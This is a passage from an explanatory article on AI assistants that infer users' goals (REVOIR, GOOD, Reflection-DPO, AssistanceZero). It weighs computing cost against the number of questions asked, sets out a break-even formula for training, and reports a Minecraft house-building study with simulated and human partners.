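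The extra time didn't always improve the results. In the shop, the prompted version with o4-mini took 43 minutes to get the same score as a baseline that finished in under four. In the household, though, the pairwise version with GPT-4.1-mini took ten extra minutes and did much better.

REVOIR shows more directly how an assistant can use more computing to ask less of its user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues counted the tokens each method used on ambiguous factual questions. They used a small Llama model and did not let the user correct the answer.

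| Method | Tokens per conversation | Questions | Correctness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 2,600 | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| REVOIR, strictest limit on message length | 10,600 | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, loosest limit | 21,500 | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| ReAct, best of 20 attempts at each step | 73,900 | 5.6 | 0.564 |

With the strictest limit, REVOIR gave answers about as good as ReAct's while asking half as many questions. It used 8,000 more tokens, or about 4,300 for each question it avoided. Suppose, for illustration, that a million tokens cost \$1 and that answering a question takes ten seconds of a user's time, valued at \$20 an hour. Avoiding a question then costs less than half a cent in computing and saves the user time worth between 5 and 6 cents. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also assume that the cost of tokens is small compared with the user's effort.

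Whether REVOIR is worth using depends on how much its user dislikes questions. It gave the best balance of any method tested if the user would give up more than 0.008 in correctness to avoid one question. If the user didn't mind questions at all, making 20 attempts at every step would be better. Waiting time also matters. An online shopper may not mind if a basket takes eight minutes, but someone in the kitchen would rather spend ten seconds answering a question than wait another minute for the robot to work it out.

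### When training pays for itself

Offline training is a large expense that a company pays once, while online inference adds a small one for every user. Let $F$ be the one-off cost of collecting data and training, and let $c_{\text{off}}$ and $c_{\text{on}}$ be the cost of serving one user with each method. For $N$ users, the offline route costs $F + N c_{\text{off}}$ and the online route costs $N c_{\text{on}}$. If $c_{\text{on}}$ is larger than $c_{\text{off}}$, the offline route is cheaper once

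$$N > \frac{F}{c_{\text{on}} - c_{\text{off}}}$$

Suppose a shopping assistant does 100 tasks a year for each user. The online version, which simulates the user's answers, costs 4 cents per task in computing. The trained version costs 1 cent per task, plus \$60,000 for training. Both ask two questions per task, and each question takes 5 cents' worth of the user's time. Over one year, the online version costs \$14 per user and the trained version costs \$11 before training, so training pays for itself within the year if there are more than 20,000 users. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

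| Assumption | Online, per user | Offline, per user | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | \$14.00 | \$11.00 | 20,000 users |
| Computing costs a quarter as much | \$11.00 | \$10.25 | 80,000 users |
| Automatic comparisons cut training to \$6,000 | \$14.00 | \$11.00 | 2,000 users |
| The trained model asks 9.5 questions per task | \$14.00 | \$48.50 | Never |

Cheaper computing favours online inference, and cheaper data favours training. In the last row, the trained model asks as many questions as Reflection-DPO did in the breakfast task, while the online version still asks two, as REVOIR does. The trained model then costs more for each user, so its disadvantage grows as users are added. Penalising unnecessary questions during training could prevent this.

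Mistakes can easily cost more than the computing. If a wrong basket costs \$5 to fix, avoiding one mistake per hundred tasks saves 5 cents per task, which is more than the 3 cents that training saves in computing. An online assistant that was right 1 percentage point more often would then be cheaper at any number of users. So the missing comparison between GOOD and a preference-trained model matters more to a company's decision than the price of tokens.

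A company that switches to a new language model may have to pay for training again, but written goals can often carry over, as CLIPR's rules did. Storing those goals also reduces the amount of online inference needed, because the user doesn't have to mention her allergy every time she wants a cake.

### AssistanceZero: practice before meeting the user

Developers can also do the computing beforehand by having an assistant practise with a simulated partner. Laidlaw and colleagues did this with AssistanceZero, which helps someone build a house in Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. Only the person can see a plan of the finished house, and the two don't talk, so the assistant has to infer the plan from what the person builds. Both get a point for each correct block placed or removed and lose one for each mistake.

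The assistant can't update a probability for every possible house, because there are more than $10^{400}$ of them. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 goals. A neural network instead predicts which type of block belongs at each place in the grid. It also predicts the person's next action, suggests actions for the assistant and estimates how well the rest of the game will go. During training, a search program uses these predictions to try out sequences of moves before the assistant makes one. The method extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level.

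The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which had to use the same noisy score to learn both how to guess the plan and how to act on its guesses. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any. The best version of PPO built 7% of the house. AssistanceZero built 27%, and with its help the simulated partner needed 158 block actions, compared with 200 when working alone.

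The method needs little data from people. The final simulated partner combined planning with imitation of five people, based on recordings of 18 building sessions. After five minutes working alone, it had finished 44% of a house on average, close to the 42% that real people managed. A partner trained to be approximately noisily rational finished 96%. Robots that rely on noisy rationality, the usual formula for human behaviour, may therefore misjudge people, at least in tasks with this many steps.

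Sixteen people then built a house with different helpers. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an experienced human player and 1.7 for an assistant that had learned to imitate one. They also needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When someone broke a block that the assistant had placed wrongly, it often removed similar ones without any further prompting. (The study had no RLHF baseline either. Laidlaw and colleagues considered single moves, such as a step to the left, too hard for people to judge.)

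AssistanceZero takes little computing to run after this training. Its results with the simulated partner were the same without search, so each move needs only one pass through the network. In the break-even formula, $F$ is high and $c_{\text{off}}$ is close to zero.

AssistanceZero is less flexible than the figure of $10^{400}$ possible goals makes it sound, because every goal is an arrangement of ten types of block in a small grid, a format the designers chose in advance. It can help with a house it has never seen, but it can't represent a wish for somewhere cosy. GOOD considers only a handful of goals at a time, but it writes them in plain language, so they can include preferences its designers didn't list in advance, such as avoiding gluten.

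Laidlaw and colleagues suggest combining the two by training a language model in an assistance game. One model would play users with written goals, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task by the end of the conversation. Unlike REVOIR, the assistant would learn when to ask without simulating answers during each task. However, a realistic simulated user would be harder to build than a realistic Minecraft partner, because people vary more in how they talk than in how they stack blocks. The researchers propose training the simulated user on real chats as well.

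The next table compares the main systems. The computing entries use different measures, so they allow only a rough comparison. Every system except AssistanceZero also depends on a language model's earlier training.

| System | Data needed beforehand | Questions per task | Computing per task | Users in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD, pairwise | None about users | As many as the planner chooses | 5.6 minutes in the shop, 13.9 in the household | Simulated; people rated some results |
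| REVOIR | None, or 12 user profiles in the prompt | About 2 per breakfast | 10,600–21,500 tokens on factual questions | Simulated; people checked some conversations |
| Reflection-DPO | About 5,000 examples from 192 simulated breakfasts | 9.5 per breakfast | Ordinary text generation, with no simulated answers | Simulated |
| AssistanceZero | 18 recorded sessions, a collection of houses and extensive simulated practice | None | One pass through a network per move | Simulated, then 16 people |
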